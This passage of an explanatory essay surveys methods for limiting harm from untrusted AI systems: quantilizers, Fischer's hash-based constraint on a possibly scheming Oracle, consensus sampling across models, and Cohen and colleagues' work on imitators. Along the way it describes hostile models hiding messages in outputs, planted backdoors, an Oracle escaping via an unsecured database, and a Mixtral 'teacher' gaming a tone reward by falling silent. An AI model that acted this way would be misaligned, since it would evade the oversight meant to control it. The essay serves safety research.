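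The reference has to be safe. If the advisers' replies lead to harm once in 100 letters, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a bound of 100 per cent on its chance of harm. The charity can choose a larger q, but it first has to find out how often its advisers do harm. After a trial of 3,000 letters without any harm, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below about one in 1,000, which gives a bound of 10 per cent at q = 0.01.

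The guarantee also assumes that readers react to the text and not to its source. Suppose that 5 in 100 readers follow a piece of bad advice when they think a person wrote it, and 20 in 100 follow it when they think an AI did. The same advice is then four times as dangerous coming from an AI. If attributing a text to an AI never made any reaction more than four times as likely, the quantilizer's factor of 100 would become 400. But the limit of four is a claim about human psychology, and no finite limit would cover a reader who always ignores advice from strangers but follows it when it comes from an AI.

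The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show how much the label matters, because participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The charity can avoid the question by telling every reader that a reply may come from an adviser or a machine, and measuring the advisers' harm under that label. The reader then sees the same thing in both cases, so the proof holds again. But it may stop holding if the machine's early replies are unusually helpful, because readers may then trust later ones more than they ever trusted the advisers, and the harm would depend on a series of messages.

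Finally, the reply must be the system's only means of influence. If the system can choose to send a reply at three in the morning, when the reader is most anxious, the charity has to include the sending time in y and compare it with when advisers write.

### A random rule for an untrusted optimiser

People sometimes have no trusted source of answers but can check whether an answer is acceptable. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer considers an "Oracle", a powerful system that is good at finding answers but may secretly choose ones that serve another goal. He would rather nobody built one, and offers his method as a last resort.

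Suppose the charity wants a leaflet on bankruptcy. A program can check that a leaflet contains twelve required facts and uses only approved sentences, and a trillion (10¹²) possible leaflets pass. Of these, 1,000 are dangerous because their wording and order would lead readers to do something that helps the Oracle. If the Oracle may choose freely among the leaflets that pass, it can pick a dangerous one.

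Fischer would add a random condition. A randomly chosen formula, called a hash function, gives every possible leaflet a number from 1 to a billion, and the charity accepts only leaflets with the number 1. Each leaflet has a one in a billion chance of getting that number, so the chance that any of the 1,000 dangerous leaflets gets it is at most one in a million. About 1,000 of the trillion acceptable leaflets should get it, and the chance that none does is at most about one in 1,000. The Oracle finds one of these leaflets, and the program checks its contents and number.

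As a result, if the Oracle tried acceptable leaflets one at a time, it would need about a billion attempts to find one with the right number. Fischer took the idea from blockchains, which make computers prove they have done a lot of work.

With a trillion numbers instead of a billion, only about one acceptable leaflet would remain. The Oracle would have almost no choice, so the charity would in effect be drawing an acceptable leaflet at random. Fischer points out that this approximates a quantilizer whose reference gives every possible output the same probability.

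Nobody knows how many acceptable or dangerous leaflets there are. Fischer expects the gap between the two numbers to be enormous because a plan for taking over the world is very hard to make. There should therefore be plenty of room to choose a number between them. If the Oracle finds nothing, the charity may be tempted to relax the condition and ask again. This is dangerous because the Oracle could withhold safe answers until the condition is loose enough to admit a harmful one. Fischer suggests comparing several Oracles but admits this would fail if they all followed the same strategy.

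### When ordinary answers are already unsafe

The writer gwern objected that dangerous answers may not be rare. In his example, people ask an Oracle for a plan to cure cancer and carefully check it for anything suspicious. The plan calls for storing results in databases, and nobody thinks to set a password on them. Within hours, strangers find the databases, copy the Oracle from the backups, and remove its safety training. The Oracle didn't warn about this common mistake because the mistake had no bearing on curing cancer, not because the Oracle was scheming.

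Fischer replied that his method is extremely useful because it removes a superintelligent adversary. Ordinary accidents and human hackers would remain, but he said these should be much easier to deal with. He said people should use the method only for goals that most acceptable answers would achieve without releasing the Oracle. He added that they could keep the Oracle off the internet and carry out its plan on a different computer. Gwern answered that people would once have said they wouldn't connect language models to the internet either.

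He added that when unsafe answers are common, a hostile Oracle needs very little choice to get one. For example, two databases might suit the plan equally well, but users of one often forget to set a password. A single bit would let the Oracle pick that one every time. Another commenter pointed out that Fischer's method draws two complete plans at random and lets the Oracle pick between them, so the Oracle can't decide what its one bit controls. If half of all acceptable plans use the riskier database, at least one of the two will use it three-quarters of the time. The Oracle can therefore raise the chance of getting that database from 50 to 75 per cent, but not to 100.

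That answers gwern's point about the single bit, but not his main objection, since a 50 per cent risk is unacceptable even without any hostile choice. Similarly, if a third of the leaflets that pass the charity's check leave readers falsely believing that bankruptcy cancels every debt, a leaflet picked at random from those that pass will mislead people a third of the time. Random choice protects against harmful answers that somebody has to search for, but only a better check protects against common ones.

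### Agreement among several models

A developer may have several AI models and believe that most are safe without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine such models into a trusted source. They want to stop harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method only requires drawing outputs from each model and knowing how likely each model was to produce them, which developers can usually calculate.

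Suppose there are three models, and the developer assumes that at least two are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws a reply from it. It then looks up the probability that each of the three models gives to that reply, and accepts the reply with a probability of

(average of the two lowest) / (average of all three).

If the models give an ordinary reply probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of 0.025/0.03, or about 83 per cent. If a hostile model sends one reply 60 per cent of the time and each of the others would send it once in 10,000 times, the algorithm has only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of accepting that reply each time it is drawn. The algorithm gives no answer if it rejects every reply for R rounds.

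The chance of drawing a particular reply in one round is the average of all three probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the two lowest, which can't be more than the average for the two safe models. Over R rounds, the chance of sending the reply is therefore at most R times that average. More generally, with k models of which s are safe,

risk of the algorithm ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

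This bound has the same form as the quantilizer's, with R in place of 1/q. Kalai and colleagues state it for sets of unsafe outputs and note that it extends easily to other measures of risk. One such measure is the chance that a reply leads its reader to harm, so the bound can cover harm that occurs through the reader without requiring a model of her. This again assumes that she reacts only to the text.

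Kalai and colleagues also show that the hostile models have no more influence than someone who sees R replies from the safe models and can forward one of them or none, a choice of at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that s models are safe, which Kalai and colleagues say is neither trivial nor inherently justified. The assumption is most plausible when the threat is deliberate sabotage, because someone who wanted to plant a hidden trigger would have to plant the same one in two of the three models. It is less plausible for faults that models share. Some prompts that defeat one model's safety training work on many others, and if all three models learned to flatter their users, their answers would agree and the algorithm would let the flattery through.

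### Silence as the price of agreement

The algorithm fails to answer with a probability of exactly (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an answer. Z depends on how much the two safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible replies, of the lower of the two probabilities they give each reply. If the overlap is at least 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1, and the algorithm fails to answer with a probability of at most 0.9ᴿ. It takes 44 rounds to bring this limit below 1 per cent. If the safe models' average risk is one in a million, the bound on the algorithm's risk is then 44 in a million.

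Safe models can overlap very little. If one of two models always begins with a greeting and the other never does, their overlap is zero, even if they give identical advice. With a third model that answers only in its own secret code, the algorithm would never return an answer. Kalai and colleagues consider low overlap a crucial limitation for long texts, but it is less of a problem for short factual or yes-or-no answers. They suggest having large models supply hints to a small, less capable model that is unlikely to be able to hide a message, so that the final texts are more alike.

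The method also discards an excellent answer if only one model can produce it. Kalai and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because that model might be the hostile one. They give the example of a random number generator that the American standards agency approved and that seemed the most elegant design available. Years later, people learned that it contained a back door for the National Security Agency.

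In a small experiment, two of three image sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have produced a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none in 30 prompts. With one round, it gave no picture for 37 per cent of the prompts, and with four rounds it always gave a picture. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test. The hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out, and both ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed completely. Thirty prompts without a hidden number are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 per cent.

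*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method is less useful when it often gives no answer, and that hostile models can make this worse by giving safe replies very low probabilities. Its alternative stores the rejected replies and, if every round fails, sends one of them. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its own experiments. It also claims that the risk is at most n times the average risk of the safe models plus a negligible amount, where n is the number of models.

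That claim doesn't hold in general. The proof needs many rounds to make the chance of reaching the last stage negligible, but it also requires that there be no more rounds than models. With three models, three rounds and Z = 0.1, the method reaches the last stage 73 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that any method that always answers must, in the worst case, make some reply at least 1/Z times as likely as the safe models would on average. In this example that is ten times, not three. A method that always answers therefore has to give up part of the guarantee when the safe models disagree.

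### Trusted people and imitations of them

The debt charity can't collect every reply its advisers might write, so in practice it would train a model to imitate them and use that model as the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the bound much weaker than it looks.

A careful imitator should be unsure what an adviser would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the advisers, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. One program might be "reply as the advisers do", and another "reply as the advisers do until somebody first asks about a digital pound, and then write whatever gets the highest score". If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both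 fit the past letters equally well, so no number of past letters can change that ratio.

When the first letter about a digital pound arrives, the imitator therefore gives the highest-scoring reply a probability of about one in a million, even if no adviser would send that reply. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to one in 10,000. If the second program were only 10 bits longer, the quantilizer could raise it to about one in ten. The quantilizer's risk would still be at most 100 times the imitator's, as its bound guarantees, but the advisers' own risk was zero.

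Cohen and colleagues consider systems whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator must stay below a limit. Developers trained the leading language models of the time with a similar penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple, unprecedented event, such a system can get close to the highest possible score while using little of its limit. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

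They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. A copy of Mixtral played a teacher and earned a reward when the student, played by the original model, replied in a positive tone. The researchers limited how far the teacher's behavior could move from the original model's. The stricter limit would let the teacher always do something that the original would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations.

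The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the program that scored the student's tone gave silence a neutral 0.5. Switching to silence used up most of the limit in the first few replies, and staying silent then used almost none. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the teacher had probably moved much further from real people than from the imitator. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above those of the teacher with the stricter limit 85 per cent of the time. Silence isn't a catastrophe, and the researchers say that current systems were too weak to show the failure in their theorem exactly. But the experiment shows that a system can adopt simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out.

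The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the advisers and gives each reply the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true description is in the set, which can be made very likely, the imitator never gives a reply a higher probability than the advisers do, so any bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the advisers. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As in consensus sampling, disagreement leads the system to abstain instead of giving a risky answer, but here an adviser can write the reply.

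The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but nobody knows a practical way to build one. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible description of what the advisers would do.
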